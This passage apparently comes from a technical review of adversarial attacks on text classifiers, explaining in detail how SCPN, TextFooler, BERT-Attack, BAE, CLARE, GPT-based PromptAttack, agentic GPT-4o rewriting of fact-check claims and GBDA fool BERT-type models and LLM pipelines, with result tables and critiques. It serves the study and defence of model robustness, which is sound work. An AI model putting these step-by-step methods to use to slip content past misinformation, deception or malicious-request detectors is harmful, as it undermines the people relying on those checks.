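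"Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks" started from more than 50 million sentence pairs made by back-translation and used a parser to label each sentence's grammatical structure. The generator learned to produce one sentence of a pair from the other sentence and the desired structure. The attacker supplies only a template, the top two levels of a parse tree, such as a prepositional phrase followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full parse, and another writes the sentence. With this template, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and a sentiment classifier mislabeled the new sentence.

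Iyyer and colleagues ran their tests on SST, the source of SST-2, and SICK, a set of short sentence pairs for judging entailment. For each text, they generated paraphrases from ten templates and compared them with the ten most probable back-translations. They counted a text as broken if at least one of its paraphrases changed the prediction of the victim model, a recurrent network. Crowd workers then labelled a sample of the successful paraphrases.

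| Method and dataset | Texts broken | Successful paraphrases that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| SCPN, SST | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Back-translation, SST | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SCPN, SICK | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Back-translation, SICK | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough genuine success rate on SST of 32% for SCPN and 14% for back-translation. The controlled paraphrases therefore still succeed more often after correcting for paraphrases that no longer fit their original label.

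Both methods sometimes lose content. Back-translation changed "corruption and ruthlessness" to "corruption and recklessness" in one successful attack, which altered the meaning but probably not the sentiment. SCPN may drop or distort content that doesn't fit the template. For example, it turned "You seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "look at the time the thief comes". It also dropped "moody, heartbreaking" from the start of a film review, which removed part of the evidence for the original label.

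### TextFooler

TextFooler uses synonyms, as EDA does, but consults the victim model at every stage. It needs score access and works as follows:

1. **Rank the words.** The attack deletes each word in turn and queries the victim. A word's importance is the resulting fall in the probability of the correct class. If the predicted class changes, the attack adds the rise in the new class's probability. Suppose the victim gives a review 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative". Deleting "moving" changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, so its importance is 0.15. Deleting "wonderful" changes them to 0.30 and 0.70, so its importance is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20. The attack then discards function words.
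2. **Find synonyms.** For the most important word, the attack takes up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It uses embeddings that researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms, because ordinary ones often place "good" close to "bad".
3. **Filter them.** A candidate must be the same part of speech as the original word. The attack also encodes the whole text before and after the swap with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into one vector, and rejects the swap if the two vectors are not similar enough.
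4. **Swap.** The attack queries the victim with each remaining candidate. If any of them change the predicted class, it picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that most lowers the correct class's probability and moves on to the next word.

The search is greedy because it never reconsiders an earlier swap. The third step is ambiguous because Jin and colleagues describe it as comparing the altered text with the original, but their pseudocode compares each new version with the partly altered text. Under the pseudocode, every swap in a series could pass the test while the text drifts far from its original meaning.

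The attacks targeted a fine-tuned BERT-base, using 1,000 texts per dataset. MR consists of single-sentence film reviews, and the MNLI figures are for test pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
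| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

TextFooler took roughly five to eight queries per word of text. It changed 9 or 10 of the 43 words in an average AG News item. BERT was somewhat harder to fool than older models. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced a recurrent network's accuracy to 0.3% with 666 queries and 5.1% of the words changed.

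The sentence-similarity filter has a small effect. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, and only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. Jin and colleagues explain that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts shorter than about 20 words, so the filter offers little protection on SNLI. Even with the filter on, the attack replaced "very expressive" with "very affective" in a description of faces.

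TextFooler's main assumption is that words close together in its synonym space mean the same thing in context. It changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", although "testify" is close to a different sense of "show". Even a reasonable synonym can change the correct answer. If the first sentence of a pair mentions a running kid, it entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". Human raters still gave original and altered sentences the same label 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI.

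### TextAttack

By 2020, researchers had published many attacks, but the results were hard to compare because each attack had its own code, test sample and victim model. *TextAttack* divided every attack into the same four parts, which showed how much the attacks had in common. Of the 16 attacks it lists, 8 use TextFooler's search, a greedy pass through the words in order of importance, and 6 take replacements from the same kind of synonym embeddings.

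The package has three modes. Augmentation mode queries no model. The user sets the share of words to change and the number of variants, and EDA is one of the ready-made recipes. In attack mode, the search queries a fixed victim model. Training mode attacks the model being trained, replaces the training texts with the attacked versions, and regenerates them periodically as the model's weaknesses change.

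A shared framework also lets researchers run different attacks on the same model. One test used a recurrent network trained on 3,000 examples from SST-2, with 77.30% accuracy on unaltered text. TextFooler lowered this to 2.23%, DeepWordBug to 23.46%, the typing-error attack by Pruthi and colleagues to 59.01% and the word-level version of HotFlip to 64.57%. Each attack had its own constraints, so these results don't show that synonyms are inherently more damaging than misspellings. For example, HotFlip's limits on similarity and number of changes rule out many swaps that TextFooler could make.

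These attacks are still standard tests. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) evaluates a defence against TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, a 2019 attack that uses WordNet synonyms. All three attacks run with TextAttack's default settings. Using the same attacks and settings across papers makes results easier to compare, but a defence that does well against these three may still fail against a newer attack.

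### Swapping words or rewriting the sentence

*Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) tests how much the victim model's outputs help an attacker who already has a set of whole-sentence paraphrases. Against BERT on AG News, paraphrases succeeded 63.4% of the time with no feedback, 68.1% when the attacker saw the predicted class, and 75.2% when the attacker saw class probabilities and chose the most damaging candidate. On IMDB, the rates were 38.2%, 42.9% and 54.7%.

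Feedback therefore helps, but even the attacker with no feedback did well on AG News, which is a reason to doubt that the paraphrases preserved the original meaning. Their average similarity to the originals, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, was only 0.58. Some paraphrases counted as successes may have lost the information needed to identify the topic.

Moraffah and Liu's attack, S2B2, uses the victim model's probabilities to guide how it writes new texts as well as which one it chooses. It encodes the original text as a vector, adds random noise to make 20 nearby vectors and decodes each into a new text. It queries the victim with these texts, then shifts the centre of the noise towards those that came closest to fooling the model. It repeats this 50 times, for up to 1,000 queries per original text.

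The next table compares S2B2, SCPN and TextFooler as attacks on BERT. Each cell gives the success rate, then the similarity between the altered text and the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. The TextFooler success rates are calculated from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues report. They fine-tuned their own classifiers, so small differences mean little.

| Attack | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
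|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (word swaps) | 87% / 0.57 | 85% / 0.86 | 93% / 0.74 |
| S2B2 (whole text, with probabilities) | 81% / 0.72 | 62% / 0.65 | 67% / 0.71 |
| SCPN (whole text, no feedback) | 63% / 0.58 | 38% / 0.44 | 48% / 0.45 |

Word swaps succeeded more often on all three datasets, and by a wide margin on the longer reviews. They also kept IMDB reviews much closer to the originals, as expected when only about 13 of 215 words change. On the short AG News items, where TextFooler changed more than a fifth of the words, S2B2 stayed closer to the originals.

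A bad word swap leaves a local error, such as "testify", that a reader notices at once, while a bad paraphrase may read well but omit something from the original. Fluency varies widely among whole-sentence attacks. On IMDB, S2B2's texts had a perplexity of 99 and SCPN's 165. Moraffah and Liu did not include word swaps in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether they are more readable than whole-sentence attacks.

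The choice of measure can also favour one approach. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses a composite score that depends partly on how many characters differ from the original. A paraphrase therefore loses points even if it preserves the meaning perfectly, while a single swapped word barely affects the score.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

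Word swaps have fooled BERT less often in recent tests than in the original ones. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* reports success rates for TextFooler of 49.1% to 66.7% on three datasets, compared with the roughly 80% to 96% that Jin and colleagues originally reported. The datasets differ, so the lower rates don't show that BERT classifiers have become harder to fool.

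*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports three word-swapping attacks on a BERT classifier with 95.14% accuracy on AG News. The attacks lowered accuracy only to between 73% and 83%, while changing 7% to 12% of the words and using 27 to 218 queries per text. TextFooler had lowered accuracy on the same dataset to 12.5%, but it changed 22% of the words and used 357 queries. In the 2026 test, the attack that changed the most words also lowered accuracy the most. Heavy rewriting probably explains part of TextFooler's high success, although a proper test would run all of these attacks on the same model with the same limits on word changes and queries.

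Synonym embeddings are less useful outside ordinary prose. In *WADBERT* (2026), TextFooler had the lowest success rate of five attacks on a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests. The paper attributes this to ineffective substitutions from TextFooler's nearest-neighbour search, which is plausible because many parts of a web request have no synonyms.

*Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested a ModernBERT detector of AI-generated text that had already been trained on attacked examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 59.3% of texts with mixed character edits, 53.3% with mixed word edits and 51.2% with paraphrased sentences. The paper concludes that ModernBERT resists simple noise but fails when the changes affect meaning. Simple character edits did have almost no effect, but the detection rate for mixed character edits was only 8.1 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, a much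 smaller gap than this conclusion implies.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) tested whole-text rewriting on a ModernBERT classifier that separates lies from truthful statements. The measure was AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a random lie as more deceptive than a random truth, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rewriting by people lowered it from 0.86 to 0.59, and rewriting by language models lowered it to 0.77. After the language models' rewriting, the classifier called almost everything truthful, recognising 96% of the truthful statements but only 9% of the lies. Lies still tended to get higher deception scores than truths, so the classifier's owner could catch more of them by lowering the score at which it calls a statement a lie. That would help less against the human rewrites, because the classifier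 had little ability to rank those lies above truths. Two simpler classifiers could also distinguish rewritten statements from originals well above chance, which gives the owner another way to catch the attack.

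## From 2020: language models that propose the replacement words

TextFooler takes synonyms from a fixed table regardless of context, so the candidates for a word with several senses can include synonyms for the wrong sense. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a lookup for "poor" may return "broke", although "terrible" would preserve both the grammar and the meaning. TextFooler also cannot replace words missing from its table, such as "cybersecurity" in one news item.

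*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tried keeping the table and using GPT-2 to reject the synonyms that didn't fit. This lowered the perplexity of the attacked AG News items from 331 to 145, but it also lowered the success rate against BERT from 56.1% to 23.1%, because the filter removed bad synonyms without supplying better ones.

Three attacks from 2020, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, get their candidates from a masked language model instead, so the candidates depend on the rest of the sentence.

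### BERT-Attack step by step

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) involves two copies of BERT. One is the victim, fine-tuned as a classifier. The attacker privately runs the other, which is the public pre-trained model and still predicts words.

The attack begins by finding the words that matter most to the victim. It replaces each word in turn with the mask token, sends the result to the victim and records how far the score of the correct class falls:

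importance of a word = score for the full sentence − score with that word masked

If a review scores 4.0 for "positive" and masking "wonderful" lowers this to 1.5, BERT-Attack gives "wonderful" an importance of 2.5. TextFooler ranks words in much the same way, but deletes each word instead of masking it. After ranking the words, BERT-Attack keeps only a set percentage from the top.

To find candidate replacements, the attack gives the original sentence to the pre-trained BERT with nothing masked and takes the K most likely tokens at every position. BERT can make predictions for visible words because its pre-training required it to predict some tokens that were left unchanged, as well as masked ones. Li, Ma and colleagues explain the choice with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" is masked, "dog" is just as good an answer, but leaving "cat" visible shifts the predictions towards similar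 words. Leaving the words visible also saves time, since one run of the model produces candidates for the whole sentence.

The tokenizer splits rare words into pieces, so BERT predicts pieces instead of whole words. The attack lists every combination of the K candidates for each piece, joins them into words and keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity. A word split into t pieces has K^t combinations, or 125,000 for three pieces with K = 50. Skipping split words weakened the attack only slightly, and BERT's accuracy under attack on Yelp rose from 5.1% to 7.1%.

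The rest of the attack is a greedy search like TextFooler's, starting with the most important word. Before trying the candidates on the victim model, the attack discards function words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms that it finds in a dictionary.

On IMDB, BERT-Attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 queries per text. TextFooler left accuracy about two percentage points higher, changed more words and used more than twice as many queries. BERT-Attack's advantage over TextFooler was similar on AG News, where it left accuracy at 10.6% and changed 15.4% of the words. TextFooler did better on the short second sentences of SNLI pairs, where it lowered accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack. Li, Ma and colleagues suspect that such short sentences give BERT too little context.

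They also tested how much the ranking contributes. On MNLI, the attack reduced accuracy to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, 20.2% when it took words at random and 27.2% when it started with the least important. Even the reverse order fooled the victim model on most texts, so much of the drop in accuracy must come from the candidate words themselves. That could mean BERT is very fragile, or that many of the candidates change the correct answer.

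### BERT-Attack does not use gradients

BERT-Attack needs access to the victim model's output scores, which Li, Ma and colleagues describe as the only guidance available to the attacker. It does not compute gradients through the victim.

*Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Waghela, Sen and Rakshit, 2024) describes BERT-Attack in two conflicting ways. It first says that the attacking BERT computes gradients of the victim's loss and adjusts the input tokens to increase it. A few paragraphs later, it says that BERT-Attack relies on masked-word prediction and would benefit from gradient-based methods. The second description is correct. The gradients are part of the paper's proposed modification, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. The confusion may come from the original BERT-Attack paper, which compares its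 word ranking to the use of gradients in attacks on images.

They also criticise BERT-Attack for not explicitly considering whether the altered text resembles the original in meaning, but its experiments did apply a minimum similarity score from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

Keeping a classifier's weights secret blocks direct gradient attacks, but a classifier that returns class probabilities can still be attacked with BERT-Attack. TextGrad is a different attack that uses gradients to choose among the replacement words that a language model proposes.

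### Inserting and merging words

BAE deletes words to rank their importance, as TextFooler does, then masks a word and uses BERT to propose 50 replacements. It rejects replacements that are a different part of speech and texts whose similarity to the original, again measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, is below 0.8. It can also insert a new word beside an important one by adding a mask there and filling it.

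Inserting words was more effective than replacing them. On IMDB, replacement lowered BERT's accuracy from 85% to 46%, while insertion lowered it to 31%. Allowing either operation at each word lowered it to 22%, and performing both at each word lowered it to 16%. TextFooler lowered it to 32% in the same test.

Some insertions expose a real error by the classifier. BERT correctly labelled "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive, but labelled "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises" as negative, even though the added words don't make the sentence less favourable.

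Without insertion, BAE was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that the victim and the masked language model are too similar, since both started from the same weights, so words proposed by one barely affect the other. CLARE's results only partly support this. When Li, Zhang and colleagues used BERT instead of a small RoBERTa to propose words, the success rate against a BERT victim fell only from 79.1% to 78.4%, but the attack had to change 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%.

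CLARE, their own attack, adds a third operation. It can replace a token, insert one, or merge two neighbouring tokens into one, as when "cybersecurity chief" becomes "chief". Merging is limited to noun phrases. For each operation at each position, a candidate z has to pass two tests:

- the masked language model gives z a probability above k, given the words around the gap
- the similarity between the original text and the text with z is above ℓ

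CLARE picks the passing candidate that minimizes the victim model's probability for the correct class. It keeps the best of the three operations at each position, then applies these edits from most to least damaging until the predicted class changes.

BERT-Attack and BAE choose which word to change before choosing its replacement. CLARE scores the position and the new word together, which avoids wasting changes on an important word that has no damaging substitute, but it needs more queries. Testing 20 candidates for three operations at each of 40 positions takes 2,400 queries, whereas BERT-Attack ranks the same 40 words with about 40.

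On AG News, BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% of texts, and CLARE succeeded on 66.7% when it could only replace words. Li, Zhang and colleagues credit this small lead to CLARE's better choice of positions, but unlike BERT-Attack, CLARE also hides the original word and uses RoBERTa for its candidates. Combining operations brought a larger gain. CLARE succeeded on 68.1% of texts when it could only insert, 47.2% when it could only merge and 79.1% when it could do all three.

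Their most informative test removed the requirement that a word fit its context. The attack's success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but perplexity rose from 86 to 163. The masked language model therefore makes the sentences more natural but lowers the attack's success rate.

### Why a fitting word can reverse the meaning

A masked language model estimates which words could fill a gap, and words with opposite meanings often appear in the same places. Suppose an attacker masks the last word of the review "The film was good". The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

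| Word in the gap | Probability from the masked language model | Victim's probability for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| bad | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| fine | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| long | 0.02 | 0.45 |

All four words produce natural English sentences. An attacker who picks the word that most lowers the probability of "positive" will pick "bad" and record a success, although the victim model has classified the new sentence correctly. As in other augmentation attacks, the search favours words that reverse the meaning, because a good classifier's output changes most when the meaning changes.

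Each attack has filters against replacements that change the meaning, but every filter misses some. BERT-Attack leaves "good" visible to the language model, which favours related words, but antonyms are closely related too. A dictionary of antonyms removes "bad" but may not list "long" or "forgettable", and BERT-Attack only uses it for sentiment tasks. A part-of-speech filter doesn't help here because all the candidates are adjectives. Similarity between sentence vectors is also a weak test, since "The film was good" and "The film was bad" share a topic, a structure and three of their four words.

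Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the problem with "the food was good" and rely on the similarity filter to solve it. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that some of their candidates are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. TextFooler's synonym embeddings protect it better against replacing "good" with "bad", but not against the "broke" substitution.

### How the three attacks compare

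Li, Zhang and colleagues ran CLARE, BERT-Attack and TextFooler on the same BERT classifiers. They left out BAE because they said it performs about as well as BERT-Attack. Each cell shows the success rate, the share of words changed and the perplexity of the successful texts.

| Attack | Yelp | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% / 16.6% / 163 | 56.1% / 23.3% / 331 | 89.8% / 14.9% / 228 |
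| BERT-Attack | 71.8% / 10.7% / 91 | 63.4% / 7.9% / 91 | 87.8% / 8.1% / 143 |
| CLARE | 79.7% / 10.3% / 84 | 79.1% / 6.1% / 86 | 97.8% / 7.5% / 137 |

BERT-Attack's success rate was similar to TextFooler's, with no consistent advantage, but it made far fewer changes and produced more fluent text. CLARE did best on every measure in a test that its own developers designed.

The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. BERT-Attack's original results on AG News amount to a success rate of about 89% with 15.4% of the words changed, compared with 63.4% and 7.9% in the tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues. They gave every attack the same similarity filter, which compares the words around each change, and used only texts of up to 100 tokens. They also kept the punctuation, because they had found that removing it makes the victim model easier to fool.

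Human ratings are harder to compare because no group of judges saw all three attacks. For BERT-Attack, three judges classified 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of IMDB and MNLI. Their accuracy fell from 91% on the original texts to 85% on the altered ones for IMDB, and from 90% to 70% for MNLI. The MNLI result suggests that roughly a fifth of the altered pairs had lost their original label or become too confusing to judge. In one published example, the attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", and the victim model no longer classified it as a contradiction of "All of the rooms have balconies", though this is not clearly a mistake.

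Human judges identified the original sentiment of 84% to 85% of the texts in which BAE had replaced words, 79% to 83% of TextFooler's texts, and 90% to 96% of unaltered texts. They also found BAE's texts more natural than TextFooler's. When BAE both replaced and inserted words, the judges' accuracy fell slightly, to between 79% and 84%, although the average similarity score from the Universal Sentence Encoder rose. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as a sign that the encoder is a poor substitute for human judgment.

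In CLARE's evaluation, judges compared it with TextFooler on 300 news items. They preferred CLARE's version for closeness in meaning in 56% of responses and TextFooler's in 16%, with the rest neutral. On fluency, the split was 42.5% to 8.9%. However, the judges were instructed to ignore differences in names and numbers, and 64% of CLARE's replacements on this dataset fell on nouns. One of its edits changed the city in a baseball report from Los Angeles to "Milwaukee NEXT", which a judge following the instructions would not have counted against it.

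The judges also assigned topics to the altered items and agreed with the original label on 68% of CLARE's and 70% of TextFooler's. They agreed on only 71% of the unaltered items, partly because business and technology news overlap. Because the judges disagreed with the labels so often even on clean text, their answers are weak evidence of what an attack has changed.

### Asking a chatbot to rewrite the text

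A large generative model can follow an instruction such as "paraphrase this sentence", so an attacker no longer has to build a list of candidate replacements for each word. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) had the victim model write the attack on itself. The victims were GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all since superseded, which were prompted to classify texts rather than fine-tuned to do so.

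The method, PromptAttack, sends the model a prompt with three parts: the original text and its correct label, an instruction to write a new version that has the same meaning but should receive a different label, and the kind of edit to make. There are nine kinds of edit, including misspelling up to two words, using synonyms, adding a meaningless user handle and changing the sentence structure. An automatic filter then rejects rewrites whose BERTScore against the original is too low. BERTScore compares two texts by matching each token's contextual vector to the most similar one in the other text. For character and word edits, the filter also rejects rewrites that change more than 15% of the words.

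The attacker tries all nine versions on the victim and keeps one that works, which requires only hard-label access. With five sample edits in each prompt, the attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 75.2% of SST-2 texts and on an average of 48.3% across all tasks. AdvGLUE, a ready-made collection of attacks on BERT-type models, averaged 25.5%. PromptAttack had an advantage because it wrote its texts specifically for the victim model.

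Much of the attack's success came from having nine attempts. The most successful single instruction, changing the sentence structure, averaged only 17.0%. Altering up to two letters averaged 16.6%, and asking for synonyms 6.8%. One or two synonyms seldom change the victim model's prediction without a search guided by its scores.

Xu and colleagues also tested the texts written against GPT-3.5 on fine-tuned classifiers. They again kept whichever of the nine versions worked, so this transfer attack needs hard-label access to the second victim too. It succeeded on 78.4% of SST-2 texts against BERT and 74.9% against RoBERTa, but on only about 20% to 24% of MNLI texts.

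Weak classifiers may not account for all of the high rates on SST-2. The prompt asks the model to preserve a sentence's meaning while changing the label a classifier gives it. These demands conflict because a sentence with the same meaning should keep its label, and the model can change the label by changing the meaning. One negative review described a film as an "endurance challenge" with nothing interesting in it. The rewrite called it an "exhilarating" challenge, and GPT-3.5 classified it as positive. If several unrelated models all change their answer on such a text, the most likely explanation is that the sentiment changed. The filter missed this rewrite because it measures overall similarity, not sentiment.

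### Rewriting with feedback

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, April 2026) tested a rewriter that revises its approach after each failure. The rewriter attacked four systems that look up evidence for a political claim and then judge the claim true or false. Three use large language models, and the fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that searches by matching words. The attacker saw only the verdict and had ten queries per claim.

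One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim. The rewrite must then pass two similarity tests, a grammar check, and a GPT-4o check that the central assertion is unchanged. If it fails a check or doesn't change the verdict, a second copy of GPT-4o uses the record of earlier attempts to write new instructions for the first. The process costs about 30 to 50 cents per claim.

| Victim | Rewriting with revised instructions | Rewriting with fixed instructions | CLARE |
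|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.3% | 35.9% | 1.5% |
| ICL | 30.4% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity | 20.0% | 14.6% | 0.5% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 95.0% | 26.6% |

ClaimBuster's result is partly an artefact of the scoring, because the system often answered "not enough information" when the wording changed, and that answer counted as wrong.

The comparison that shows a very large gap between rewriting and CLARE is lopsided, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge. CLARE needs class probabilities, which these victim models don't return, so it attacked a RoBERTa surrogate instead. It also had the same limit of ten queries. The claims average about 100 characters, or perhaps 17 words, so an attack of this kind would run out of queries before testing every word once.

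The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can find successful rewrites within a budget too small for the usual word-by-word search. Bethany and colleagues also argue, based on the version with fixed instructions, that most of the gap comes from rewriting whole sentences. The experiment doesn't establish this, because that version could also try its texts directly on the victim model. A fair test would give the same direct access to a word-swapping attack designed for hard labels.

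The rewrites are fluent. Their average perplexity was between 73 and 111, compared with 207 for the original claims, whereas word swaps normally raise perplexity. They were also 28% to 54% longer, harder to read and full of hedges such as "reportedly" and "potentially". Adding a hedge can change whether a claim is true, because a politician can be reported to have said something he never said. Human judges helped to set the similarity thresholds by rating 200 other pairs of claims, but nobody checked the successful rewrites, so the share that kept their original meaning is unknown.

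Defenders could also exploit the style of the rewrites. When GPT-4o simplified each claim before the fact-checker received it, the attack's success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL and from 20.0% to 10.4% against Perplexity. The attacker in this test did not know about the simplifier.

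## 2021: optimising a probability distribution over whole sentences

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE search by trial and error, sending the victim model one altered text after another. HotFlip uses gradients instead, but it estimates the effect of swapping in a distant token from the gradient at the current one. In 2021, Guo and colleagues avoided this extrapolation by optimising probabilities instead of text. Their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of appearing at each position, adjusts these probabilities in small steps, and then samples sentences from them.

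### Blending tokens

GBDA stores its probabilities as a table of weights, Θ, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns a row into probabilities by raising e to the power of each weight and dividing by the row's total. Drawing one token from each row gives a complete sentence. The attacker wants a table whose sentences fool the victim model on average:

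minimise, over Θ, the average of ℓ(z, y; h) for sentences z drawn from Θ

Here ℓ is the margin loss, which reaches zero once a wrong class leads by κ.

A drawn sentence consists of whole tokens, and a gradient can't pass through the act of picking one. During the search, GBDA therefore gives the victim model a blend of tokens at each position. If π(j) is the share of token j in the blend, e(j) is its embedding and V is the size of the vocabulary, the model receives:

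e(π) = π(1)e(1) + π(2)e(2) + … + π(V)e(V)

Suppose the original token's embedding is at (1, 0) and a candidate's is at (2, 0.3), with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The blend is at (1.1, 0.03). Raising the candidate's share to 0.11 moves the blend slightly, to (1.11, 0.033), so the attacker can compute how the loss responds. When one token has a share of 1, the blend is that token's embedding.

The gradient with respect to these shares contains the same dot products that HotFlip compares. HotFlip uses them to predict the effect of a full swap, whereas GBDA takes a small step, recomputes the gradient from the new blends and repeats this 100 times, adjusting all positions together. This should work better when the loss is curved or when swaps only work in combination.

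The drawback is that the blends are averages of embeddings, which BERT's training never included. A blend of two words might fool BERT even if neither word would, so a low loss during the search doesn't guarantee success, and the attacker still has to test real sentences.

### Gumbel-softmax

If GBDA used the table's probabilities directly as the shares, the search could settle on a mixture, such as half "good" and half "dull", instead of a single token. GBDA avoids this by adding random noise with Gumbel-softmax, a method from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016).

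The method starts from an older way of drawing a token at random. For each token, take a random number u between 0 and 1, compute the noise g = −log(−log u), and add it to the token's weight. The token with the largest sum wins, and each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. Picking the largest sum has no useful gradient, so Jang and colleagues replaced this step with another softmax:

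share of token j = exp((Θ(j) + g(j)) / T) ÷ the total of this expression over all tokens

The temperature T controls how close the result is to a single token. The table shows the calculation for one draw, using three tokens and made-up noise values.

| Token | Weight | Probability | Noise | Sum | Share at T = 1 | Share at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
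| fine | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| bad | 0.0 | 0.09 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

"Fine" gets the largest weight in this draw, although "good" is more probable. At a temperature of 0.1, the victim model receives almost exactly the embedding of "fine", while at 1 it receives a clear mixture of embeddings. Another draw would have different noise and might favour a different word, so the average loss is low only if most draws mislead the model.

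Lowering the temperature brings the blends closer to real tokens but makes the gradients vary more from draw to draw. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it gradually. Guo and colleagues don't state their temperature, but their released code, Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, calls the Gumbel-softmax function without setting one, so it stays at the library's default of 1 throughout.

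Before GBDA, *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) used Gumbel noise to train a separate network that alters texts, whereas GBDA optimises a new table for every text. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applied Gumbel-softmax to pieces of words, with penalties that keep the changes short and visually similar to the original.

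### The complete objective

A table optimised only for the margin loss would produce sentences that fool the victim model but may be nonsense. Guo and colleagues therefore added two penalties. If π̃ stands for the blends at all positions, the objective is:

L(Θ) = average of [ℓ(e(π̃), y; h) + λ_lm × NLL(π̃) + λ_sim × ρ(x, π̃)]

The average is over draws of the noise, and the two λ values set the strength of the penalties.

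**Fluency.** NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how unlikely the text is under a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. For a blend, the penalty is the average NLL of its tokens, weighted by their shares. If "talks" has an NLL of 2, "rage" has an NLL of 12, and the blend is 80% "talks" and 20% "rage", the penalty at that position is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. Moving weight from "rage" to "talks" lowers it. The language model has to use the victim's tokenizer, so Guo and colleagues trained their own for attacking BERT.

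**Similarity.** The other penalty is ρ = 1 − R, where R is a version of BERTScore, a measure that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed for evaluating machine-written text. With u(i) and v(j) as the language model's contextual vectors for original token i and altered token j, R is a weighted average of each original token's best match:

R = sum over i of w(i) × [largest value of u(i) · v(j) over all altered tokens j]

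The weights w(i) add up to 1. They are proportional to each token's inverse document frequency, −log(share of texts that contain the token), so rare words count for more.

Suppose a text has four equally weighted tokens and the attack replaces one. If the best-match similarity is 0.98 for each unchanged token and 0.80 for the replaced one, R is 0.935 and ρ is 0.065. With λ_sim set to 100, this adds 6.5 to the loss. Guo and colleagues tried values of λ_sim from 20 to 200 but set λ_lm to 1. One reason for the large λ_sim values may be that BERTScore values cover only part of their possible range in practice, as Zhang and colleagues observed, so even a serious change lowers the score only a little.

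The similarity penalty gives rare words such as "pesticide" more weight than common ones such as "no", so changing "no" raises the penalty only slightly, even when it reverses the meaning of the sentence. This may help to explain the published example in which GBDA replaced "no" with "varying" in a statement about pesticides. The penalty mostly preserves the topic of a text, but the correct label often depends on small, common words.

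Both penalties also become weaker as the text gets longer. The published formula sums the surprise over all tokens, but Facebook's code averages it. If one odd token adds 10 to the total surprise, the fluency penalty rises by 0.23 in a 43-token text but only 0.04 in a 256-token text. BERTScore is also an average. The margin loss doesn't shrink with length, so the attack can make more changes in a long review than in a short news item.

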